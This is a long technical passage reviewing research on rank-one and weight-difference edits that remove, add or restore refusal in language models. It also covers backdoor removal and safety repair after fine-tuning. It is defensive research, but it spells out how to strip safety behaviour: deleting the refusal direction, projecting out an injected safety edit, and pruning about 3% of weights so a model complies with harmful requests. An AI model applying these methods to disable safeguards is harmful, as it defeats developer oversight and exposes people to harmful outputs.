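### From a direction in activations to a change in weights

Let r be a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, and let W be a matrix that writes its output Wx into the stream. The part of the output along r has size rᵀWx. This change deletes it for every input:

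W′ = W − r rᵀW

The subtracted matrix is the column r times the row rᵀW, so it has rank one. Mathematicians call this operation projection.

For example, let r = (0, 1) and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Then rᵀW is (3, 4), and the projection leaves the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). The result would be the same if the bottom row were (0.3, 0.4) or (30, 40). The edit's length would be 0.5 or 50 instead of 5, but nobody would have to choose it, because W and r determine it.

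Strengthening the component along r does require a choice:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

With α = 0.1 the bottom row becomes (3.3, 4.4), and with α = 1 it becomes (6, 8). The formula does not specify how large α should be. Projection is the case α = −1, so deleting and amplifying use the same rank-one matrix with different signs and sizes.

Projecting out one direction usually changes a weight matrix W only slightly. The squared length of W is the sum of ‖rᵀW‖² over any full set of perpendicular unit directions r, so in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an average direction accounts for 1/4,096 of it. Deleting that direction changes W by 1/64 of its length, or about 1.6%. Deleting a direction with a larger share would change W more, but a cap on the size of weight changes would still have to be very tight to prevent such an edit.

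### The refusal direction

A rank-one edit can remove most of a model's tendency to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Deleting this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the physical benefits of yoga. The name "refusal direction" describes this effect, but the researchers note that the direction might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

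Deleting the direction had little effect on most other abilities. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
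| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

TruthfulQA is the only test on which every model got worse. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies come close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The edit is therefore quite specific, but it still affects behaviour related to refusal.

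### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tried the opposite edit. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), changes the matrices that write into the residual stream:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is a safety direction of length 1, similar to r above, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ · x)s to the output, where w̄ · x is the average entry of Wx. For the example matrix, w̄ is (2, 3). With s = (0, 1) and α = 0.1, the edit changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (1, 3) to (1, 3.2).

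A change to a matrix cannot push every input the same way, although Abu Shairah and colleagues describe this edit as a small, consistent push towards safety. The input (1, −1) gives (−1, −1), whose average entry is negative, so the edit moves this output to (−1, −1.1), away from s. ROSI works only if the output's average entry tends to be positive when refusal is needed, or if the pushes from many matrices add up to the right result. ROSI uses the average row of W where projection uses the row rᵀW, so it is not the exact reverse of projection.

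The researchers tested ROSI on nine models with ordinary safety training and on four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them not to refuse. They used 550 harmful requests and 512 harmless ones, and an automatic classifier judged the answers to the harmful requests. The table gives percentage results for five of the nine models with ordinary safety training and all four Dolphin models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before | After | Harmless requests answered: before | After |
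|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 | 92.7 | 99.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Dolphin, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
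| Dolphin, Mistral-24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

ROSI raised refusal in every model, but the smallest Qwen model also failed to answer more harmless requests, about 44 of 512 after the edit compared with about 7 before. These requests were ordinary, and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous would have been a harder test of specificity.

The edit also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. In the WildJailbreak collection, the share that succeeded fell from 90.7% to 36.7% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 42.3% to 8.2% against Gemma-2B. The Dolphin version of Llama-3.1-8B refused every plain harmful request after the edit, but 82.3% of the jailbreaks in another collection still worked against it, down from 90.3%.

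General abilities changed little in the nine safety-trained models. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points, though accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell by more than two points in four models. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Deleting the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores, so they seem to rise and fall with a model's tendency to refuse.

The Dolphin results also show how much the edit depends on finding the right direction. These models refused so little that the researchers had to prompt them to refuse before estimating the direction. When they estimated it without this prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. The Qwen model's refusal rate, for example, fell from 50.0% to 33.6%.

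### Choosing the strength

Abu Shairah and colleagues call α a hyperparameter, but they report neither the values they used nor how they chose them. We therefore cannot tell how close the edited models were to refusing too much, or whether a smaller α would have spared the smallest Qwen model. The same α also has different effects in different matrices, because the length of the average row varies.

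Training a model too strongly towards refusal can make it refuse many harmless requests. As a baseline for its own method, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, using about 700 examples for each of five categories of harmful request. The models then refused 93–100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. This baseline used ordinary LoRA training rather than a rank-one edit.

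Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do report strengths for an edit that adds refusal. They began with the amplifying formula above, using α = 0.015 for attention matrices and 0.01 for feed-forward ones, and applied it to a Llama-2-7B chat model that others had fine-tuned on medical data. Before the edit, an automated jailbreak search succeeded 31% of the time. The rate fell to 4% when the edit used the original chat model's refusal direction, and to 25% when it used the fine-tuned model's own direction.

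Part of the difference between 4% and 25% may come from magnitude rather than direction, because the formula in the paper does not divide r by its length. The real strength of the edit is therefore α‖r‖², so doubling the length of r makes the edit four times as strong.

Their final method, SPECTRA, multiplies W by a further projection that keeps only the output directions most active on harmful requests. This is meant to make the edit act strongly on those requests and hardly at all on others, which depends on harmless requests only weakly activating the same directions.

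### Removing a backdoor while keeping refusal

Projection can also remove behaviour that an attacker has added. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model give a chosen response whenever a trigger phrase appears. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that a single direction b captures most of a backdoor's effect. But b overlaps with directions involved in refusal, so deleting it also makes the model less safe.

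Their method, NEEDLE, deletes the backdoor while keeping four refusal directions intact. If the columns of R are those four directions, the edit is:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the part of b orthogonal to all the refusal directions. The edit changes the output only along u, so the output along the refusal directions stays the same. Dividing by ‖u‖² scales the edit to cancel the whole component along b.

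For example, suppose b = (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is the only refusal direction. Then u is (0, 0.8). Plain projection would change both coordinates of the output. This edit changes only the second, so it has to be 1.25 times as long. The more b overlaps with refusal, the longer the edit, and if b lies entirely within the refusal directions, no such edit exists.

NEEDLE makes a second small change in each layer to correct for how edits to earlier layers have shifted refusal. Tests on one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B measure the effect of these precautions.

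| Version of the edit | Triggers that still worked (%) | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction deleted | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| One refusal direction preserved | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Full method, four directions preserved | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Across six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the trigger's average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left it at 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. NEEDLE reduced the models' general capability by less than 1% on average. Harmful responses rose by an average of 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 points in Qwen. The Qwen average includes a 28.5-point drop for one backdoor, without which it would have risen by about 1.2 points.

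The hardest backdoors to remove were the ones that made the model refuse harmless requests. In Qwen, 11.5% and 15.5% of their triggers still worked, as expected when the unwanted behaviour is so similar to the behaviour to be kept. NEEDLE also requires the defender to know the trigger already, so it cannot find a hidden backdoor.

### One refusal direction or many?

Kim and colleagues found that much of the overlap between backdoors and refusal lay outside the main refusal direction, which suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue this directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "concept cones" of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. Each cone consists of all the combinations of a few perpendicular directions with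 non-negative coefficients.

A cone of refusal directions is better evidence of several mechanisms if deleting each direction stops refusal than if adding each one causes it. Suppose that refusal depended only on the component along r = (0.71, 0.71). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) would increase that component, so two perpendicular directions would both cause refusal through the same mechanism. But deleting (1, 0) from an activation along r would remove only half of the component, and with five perpendicular directions equally close to r, deleting one would remove only a fifth. The directions in the cones worked for both adding and deleting, which is harder to explain with a single direction, unless a modest drop in the component is enough to stop refusal.

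Perpendicular directions can also influence each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that deleting one refusal direction could weaken another perpendicular to it. They therefore looked for directions with "representational independence", meaning that deleting one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other in any layer. They found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them at once had a greater effect, which supports the idea of separate mechanisms. But the researchers optimised all the directions for the same target responses, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

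Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, or angles of roughly 53° to 66°. They are clearly distinct, but far more similar than random directions, whose cosines would be around 0.02.

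Adding any of the directions gave similar results. As the strength increased, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. At the highest strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of each. This is weak evidence that the directions have similar effects, because any two edits look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. The similar pattern at lower strengths is better evidence.

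When Joad and colleagues deleted the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unsupported or treated the model as human. They also split the activations into simpler features and found a small core that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to one or a few kinds.

These findings are compatible with the 2024 result, because one direction can control most refusals of harmful requests even if refusal as a whole uses many. To add refusal, a direction only has to overlap with the shared core, which may be why so many directions work. Preserving refusal during another edit is harder, because an edit that protects only the main direction can still change the others.

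### When a weight edit matches a shift in activations

Much of this evidence comes from steering, in which researchers alter the model's activations as it runs rather than its weights. Projection is exactly equivalent in the two settings, since deleting r from a matrix is the same as deleting it from the matrix's output. Amplifying r in the weights also has an exact equivalent in steering, a shift along r whose size depends on the input. For weight changes in general, the equivalence is only approximate.

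Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the conditions for a common type of feed-forward layer. Its output is W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h. The vector h is the layer's input, φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Changing the weights slightly has nearly the same kind of effect as shifting h slightly, except for one extra term:

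(ΔW_d)m

A shift after the layer can account for this term, but a shift before it does not. The equivalence holds only to first order, so the changes must be small, and the shift generally has to vary with the input. A shift before the layer may also fail to match the other terms, because the outputs of W_g and W_u usually have more dimensions than h.

Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the layer has added its result to the residual stream, because this also captures changes in attention. Even there, steering and weight editing have different limits. If a layer turns x into x + F(x), changing its output weights can give x + 2F(x). Steering acts on the sum, so it may be able to give only 2x + 2F(x). This difference evidently matters little on many tasks, since trained steering came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average in their experiments, or 0.4–1.5% according to the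 conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.

A steering vector of fixed size is a further simplification. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives such vectors from weight changes by averaging their effects over many inputs. The averaging adds an error that depends on how much the effect varies between inputs. The error from the first-order approximation has a bound that grows with the square of the strength. Results from steering strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything may therefore not apply to weight edits.

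### Does the edit last?

Adding refusal is less reliable than removing it. Deleting one direction largely removed refusal in all 13 models of the 2024 study, and that edit has no strength setting to tune. After ROSI, which adds refusal, one Dolphin model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests, and a small Qwen model refused many more harmless ones. Most of the larger models lost little specificity under either edit.

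Persistence through later training is the least tested property of these edits. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not fine-tune their models after the edit, and Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether a model can relearn a deleted backdoor. Projection sets rᵀW to zero, but nothing in the mathematics stops further training from making it non-zero again.

Ordinary fine-tuning also moves the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue and found that the direction drifted throughout training, most sharply at the start. Penalising changes in the activations along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, although a strong penalty also hurt performance on the new tasks. This suggests that drift contributes to the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also attributes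 weaker refusal after fine-tuning to drift and distortion in the activations that control it.

Restoring the old refusal direction may not restore refusal. It worked well in the medical model that Chhabra and colleagues tested, but *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that it recovered little refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning meant to break the model's safety. A richer rank-one repair also failed on that model and on Yi-1.5-9B, but could succeed on OLMo-2-13B. These repairs acted on activations, so they are only indirect evidence about weight edits.

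An added refusal edit has a more basic weakness against anyone who can change the weights. ROSI writes only along s, so projecting s out of the edited matrix deletes everything that ROSI added, along with whatever W already wrote in that direction:

(I − ssᵀ)(W + α s w̄ᵀ) = (I − ssᵀ)W

The result doesn't depend on α. In the example, ROSI changed the bottom row from (3, 4) to (3.2, 4.3), and projection turns either row into (0, 0). A stronger injection can help a model resist harmful prompts, but it doesn't protect against this deletion.

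## Restoring safety by adding a weight difference

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Because the damage is a change in the weights, a developer can try to repair it with another change. Several methods add a safety vector, which is the weights of a safer model minus those of a less safe one. The repaired models give far fewer harmful answers and usually keep most of the skill they gained from fine-tuning. It is less clear whether this works because the safety vector has a special direction or because adding it undoes part of the fine-tuning.

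### Building the vector by damaging a safe model

One could build a safety vector by subtracting a pretrained model from its safety-trained version, but the difference would also contain everything else the training taught, such as how to follow instructions. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, took a safe model and damaged it on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model, on 100 harmful questions with answers that complied. The safety vector is the difference between the two:

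v = θ_chat − θ_harmful

Their method, RESTA, adds this vector to a model θ_ft that someone has fine-tuned from the same chat model:

θ_repaired = θ_ft + λv

This is negation under another name, because adding v is the same as subtracting the task vector for giving harmful answers.

Adding a safety vector v can partly undo the changes made by fine-tuning, but it can also change weights that fine-tuning left alone. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the chat model, 1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.2 after harmful fine-tuning instead. Its entry in v is −0.2, so with λ = 0.5 the repair lowers it from 1.3 to 1.2, closer to its original value. If ordinary fine-tuning had left the weight at 1.0, the same repair would lower it to 0.9, further from the original.

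Bhardwaj and colleagues used λ = 0.5 throughout instead of tuning it for each model. When they varied it for one model, the share of harmful answers approached the chat model's level at about λ = 1, and the task score hardly changed.

The tests of RESTA used models fine-tuned to follow instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, to write code and to solve mathematics problems. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to three sets of harmful questions. On average, RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, compared with 1.5% for the original chat model.

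These figures slightly overstate RESTA's effect because, for each set of questions, they come from the better of two versions. One version first deletes a random 30% of the fine-tuning change and enlarges the rest. Without that step, the LoRA figure is 6.2%. The published averages for full fine-tuning also don't match the individual scores on two of the three sets of questions, either before or after the repair. Recalculated from those scores, the overall figure still falls substantially, from about 10.9% to 2.0%.

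The repair lowered task performance only slightly. Bhardwaj and colleagues report average losses of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning, relative to the fine-tuned models' scores, or about 0.8 points and less than 0.1 points. The repair worked less well in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, it reduced the rate of harmful answers after LoRA from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the chat model.

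### Pruning the vector and shifting the activations

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, also fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, but they kept only the largest 10% of the entries in the resulting weight change and subtracted these with λ between 2 and 3. Their method then adds a vector to the repaired model's activations as it runs. They compute this vector from about 30 harmful questions paired with safe and unsafe answers. The method rescales each activation to its previous length, so this step changes only the activation's direction.

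The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful instructions. The bottom three models were fine-tuned for mathematics or code.

| Model | Untreated | Activation shift only | Weight edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.8 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| WizardMath | 79.6 | 79.6 | 51.4 | 37.7 |
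| LlamaMath | 56.7 | 49.8 | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 88.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |

The weight edit accounts for most of the improvement in the fine-tuned models, but the code model still gave harmful answers to half the instructions. Scores on school mathematics fell by only about a point. The percentages of harmful answers are not comparable with RESTA's, since the untreated Llama-2 chat model looks much less safe here. The prompt included an instruction to give only the answer, which may have discouraged refusals.

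The method also repaired damage from factual edits. Llama-2's rate on AdvBench rose from 19.8% to 25.2% after single ROME edits with harmless facts. Hazra and colleagues lowered it to 6.0% by subtracting the harm vector only in the edited layer and its two neighbours and adding the activation shift.

### Going part of the way back

A much simpler repair needs no harmful data at all. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the model before and after fine-tuning:

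θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_ft = θ₀ + λ(θ_ft − θ₀)

The right-hand side is the original model plus a shortened task vector, so merging keeps the direction of the fine-tuning change and reduces only its magnitude.

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models with LoRA on four tasks. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers.

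| Task | Harmful on AdvBench (%): fine-tuned | Merged | Harmful on HEx-PHI (%): fine-tuned | Merged | Task score: fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Medical advice | 30.1 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Code | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 89.9 | 92.7 |

Adding the weight difference had a large effect only on the medical model. The fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models gave harmful answers to less than 3% of AdvBench prompts before the addition, so there was little to repair.

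Choosing λ by task score alone also leaves safety partly to chance. Farn and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. When fine-tuning has changed the direction of the weights only slightly, the two methods give almost the same weights for the same λ. But spherical interpolation left the medical model with 5.8% harmful answers on AdvBench, compared with 0.3% for the straight line. The most likely reason is that selecting λ by validation score gave a different value for each method.

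Merging a fine-tuned model with the original can restore safety without any direction specific to safety. Suppose that safety training left the original model at a minimum of the loss on refusals, and that fine-tuning then moved it to a minimum of the loss on the new task. Let λ be the fraction of the fine-tuning change that the merged model keeps. If both losses are quadratic along the line between the two models, the refusal loss is above its minimum by an amount proportional to λ², and the task loss by an amount proportional to (1 − λ)².

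| Share of the fine-tuning change kept (λ) | Task improvement kept | Damage to refusal remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 9% |

Keeping half of the change would preserve three quarters of the improvement and remove three quarters of the damage. The same argument applies to any other ability that the original model had learned well. Consistent with this, merging also brought Llama-3's ability to follow instructions close to its original level.

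Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restore only some of the weights to their original values. They use 256 harmful prompts to find the weights whose original values would best restore the model's internal response to them, and copy those values from the original model. They then undo some of the copying to protect the skill learned in fine-tuning. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, with a 2.93% loss in task performance. Four fifths of these models were trained on data that included harmful examples, so the results are mostly evidence about repairing worse damage than ordinary fine-tuning causes.

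### Purifying the vector and setting its length

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, alter both the direction and the length of the safety vector. They also train a safe model on harmful answers, using 1,000 examples, but they replace the model with its first-order approximation during this training. As in earlier work on CLIP, the aim is a vector that interferes less with other tasks. Then they set its length relative to the fine-tuning change τ:

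λ = β‖τ‖/‖v‖

The default β = 0.1 makes the scaled safety vector a tenth as long as τ. The method then shrinks this vector further in layers where its main singular directions overlap with those of τ.

The table compares this method, applied to the attention layers, with RESTA on three models built on Llama-3-8B. All values are percentages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety-trained reference model, gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time.

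| Model | Unsafe answers: untreated | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score: untreated | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |

RESTA made the medical model less safe. On a Mistral model, it barely changed the share of unsafe answers, from 64.8% to 64.5%, while EnchTable reduced it to 15.0%. EnchTable also helped against jailbreaks, although the most effective type still succeeded 25–45% of the time on the code and mathematics models.

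Wu and colleagues then removed parts of their method in turn, using the code model. Without scaling, the purified vector had no effect, and the model gave 80.6% unsafe answers with its task score unchanged. Scaling must have lengthened the vector here, since the unscaled one was too short to have an effect, although they describe scaling as a way to stop an overlong safety vector from interfering with the task.

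Direction mattered as well. With the same β, the full method left 2.9% of answers unsafe, compared with 63.7% for a vector from ordinary harmful training and 72.7% for one built from a model without safety training. All three vectors start at a tenth of the length of τ, so this is the closest these papers come to a comparison at equal length. It does not show that purification is essential, because RESTA's ordinary vector reached 2.0% on the same model, with different training data and scaling.

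The right length also fell within a narrow range. Unsafe answers were less common than with Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. They were rarest at about 0.12 and became more common above that.

### Keeping only the low-rank part

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, keep the general recipe but add only part of the safety vector. They run 128 harmful prompts with safe refusals through the original model and record each layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition gives the main output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. The repair for that layer is then:

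ΔW = λUUᵀV

where V is the layer's part of the safety vector. The method chooses the number of directions separately for each layer, using a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread. It can also give the leading directions extra weight.

Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the Llama results in per cent. The task score is accuracy for the two classification tasks. For the medical task, it is BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers.

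| Task | Refused on AdvBench: untreated | RESTA | LSSF | Task score: untreated | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news | 4 | 51 | 100 | 86 | 69 | 85 |
| Classifying questions | 4 | 33 | 100 | 63 | 25 | 64 |
| Medical answers | 11 | 91 | 99 | 44 | 18 | 42 |

The gap was much smaller on Qwen, where RESTA matched LSSF's accuracy on news and refused 99% of AdvBench prompts. The fine-tuning data seem to have included harmful examples, which would explain why models trained to classify news refused so few prompts. As with the code and medical models, RESTA's results vary so much that one default strength probably doesn't suit every model.

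In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but the model's score on the BBH reasoning problems fell from 68.3% to 20.0%. They then used the projection to keep only the low-rank part of this change and added that to the original model. Refusals again reached 98%, and the BBH score was 68.5%. Most of the drop in the BBH score therefore came from parts of the change that were not needed for the extra safety.

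The retained directions may not be specific to safety, because the method finds them using only harmful prompts, and some of the strongest output directions are probably active on every kind of text. A better test would compare them with the directions for harmless prompts, or keep an equal number of random directions instead.

Greater length could also partly make up for missing directions. The repaired model refused less often with fewer directions, but raising the weight on the leading ones above 2.5 brought refusals close to the original level. Zhou and colleagues' formula squares this weight, so the strongest component grew more than sixfold.

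### The missing controls

The papers on RESTA, Safety Arithmetic, merging and EnchTable do not include a random vector of equal length as a control, and neither does the main text of *LSSF*. The earlier experiments on negation in CLIP did. Without this control, a fall in harmful answers could partly reflect general disruption of the model. Stable task scores make this less likely, but they cover only a few skills.

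Safety scores are also unreliable for badly damaged models. One merging method that Wu and colleagues tested reduced a Qwen model's code score to zero and made it produce nonsense, yet the automatic judge rated 76% of its answers unsafe. A model broken by a random vector could be rated safe or unsafe depending on the judge, so the control would have to include a check that the answers still make sense.

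Of these papers, only Safety Arithmetic tests whether the model refuses harmless requests. On the harmless part of XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 6.1% to 2.6% for WizardMath, but rose slightly for Mistral, from 5.2% to 5.7%. This is good evidence that the method does not simply make models refuse more. However, the test combines the weight edit with the activation shift, so we can't tell what the weight edit would do alone. The task scores for RESTA, EnchTable and LSSF would not reveal whether a model had begun to refuse harmless questions about, say, medicines or chemicals.

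None of these experiments tests whether the repair survives further fine-tuning. The ordinary training that weakened refusal could weaken it again, so a developer who updates a model regularly might have to repeat the repair after each update.

Hazra and colleagues tested a deliberate attack on the repair by deleting the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the full method had reduced harmful answers to 8.2%. After the deletion they rose to 19.5%, compared with 26.4% for the unrepaired model. On a second set of questions, the weight edit alone gave no protection, with 12.5% harmful answers after the deletion compared with 10.5% for the unrepaired model.

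### Moving back or adding safety?

If a safety vector partly reverses the fine-tuning, it could work for the same reason as merging. Harmful and ordinary fine-tuning start from the same model and train it to answer questions in a new style, so their weight changes may overlap. Subtracting the harmful change would then also subtract some of the ordinary one.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because harm vectors also work on models that have nothing to move back from. Safety Arithmetic's weight edit reduced harmful answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, and LSSF's low-rank change made the original Llama-3.1 refuse more. In both cases the edit moved the weights away from the original model. (The vector in the Llama-3.1 experiment came from extra safety training, however, not from reversing harmful training.)

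The length of EnchTable's safety vector is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply moves the model back toward its starting point. The vector is at most a tenth as long as the fine-tuning change, so it can bring the model at most 10% closer to that point. Under the quadratic approximation, moving 10% of the way straight back would remove only 19% of the damage, but unsafe answers from the code model fell from 80.2% to 2.9%. Some of the models may also have started from versions without safety training, in which case moving back would not have restored refusal. The remaining possibility is that the short vector reverses the fine-tuning only in the few directions that affect refusal most.

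To separate the two explanations, one could split the safety vector into a part along the fine-tuning change τ and a part perpendicular to it:

v = (v · τ/‖τ‖²)τ + v⊥

Adding λv⊥ moves the model farther from its starting point, since by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance grows from ‖τ‖² to ‖τ‖² + λ²‖v⊥‖². A useful experiment would compare v⊥ with the whole safety vector v, a step straight back along τ and a random vector, all scaled to the same length. If v⊥ restored refusal about as well as v while the random vector and the step back did not, the effect would depend on a specific direction other than that of τ. If the step back did as well as v and v⊥ did little, adding a safety vector would be just an indirect way of undoing fine-tuning.

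A stricter version would rule out selective retreat by removing from v every singular direction that τ uses. This is practical after LoRA, when τ uses few directions, but not after full fine-tuning, when it uses nearly all of them.

Until someone makes that comparison, safety vectors should be judged against merging as the baseline to beat. Merging needs no harmful training data, and anyone who still has the original model can try several values of λ in minutes, though choosing between them requires testing refusals as well as performance on the new task.

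## Whether safety has its own directions in weight space

A safety vector can restore refusal even if its directions also affect other behavior. A direction is useful if moving the weights along it changes how safely the model behaves, and exclusive if it does so without changing anything else the model does. Suppose a model has two weights, refusal has the gradient (1, 0.5) and mathematical skill has the gradient (0.5, 1). To first order, the change (1, 0.5) raises refusal by 1.25 and mathematical skill by 1, so its direction is useful but not exclusive. The change (1, −0.5) raises refusal by 0.75 and leaves mathematical skill unchanged.

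Several defences depend on refusal having a few directions in weight space that no other skill uses. Such directions would let a developer block all fine-tuning along them without hindering other learning. If other skills share these directions, blocking them also prevents some of the learning that fine-tuning is meant to produce.

### Cutting out what refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for parts of Llama-2's chat models that matter for refusal and little else. They scored every weight w twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. The score estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight became zero:

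score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

They then took the weights with the highest safety scores and left out any that also scored high on ordinary instructions.

They made a similar selection among output directions. For each matrix W, a singular value decomposition of its outputs gave the main directions for refusals and the main directions for ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues then subtracted this part of W:

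ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Πˢ keeps the main refusal directions, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever they share with the main directions for ordinary answers.

Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing directions could reduce accuracy less. One edit that removed six refusal directions and protected 96 ordinary ones raised compliance with plain harmful requests from about zero to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

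Leaving out the shared part was essential. Removing only the most important refusal direction out of 4,096, with nothing protected, reduced accuracy to 38%, and random guessing on these six tests would average about 37.5%. That direction is therefore far from exclusive to refusal.

The 50% threshold is also lenient, because a model at 50% has lost about 40% of its original margin over guessing. The safety test counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so it would count nonsense too. The six-direction edit is the more convincing result because the model's accuracy did not fall.

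### A narrow safety basin

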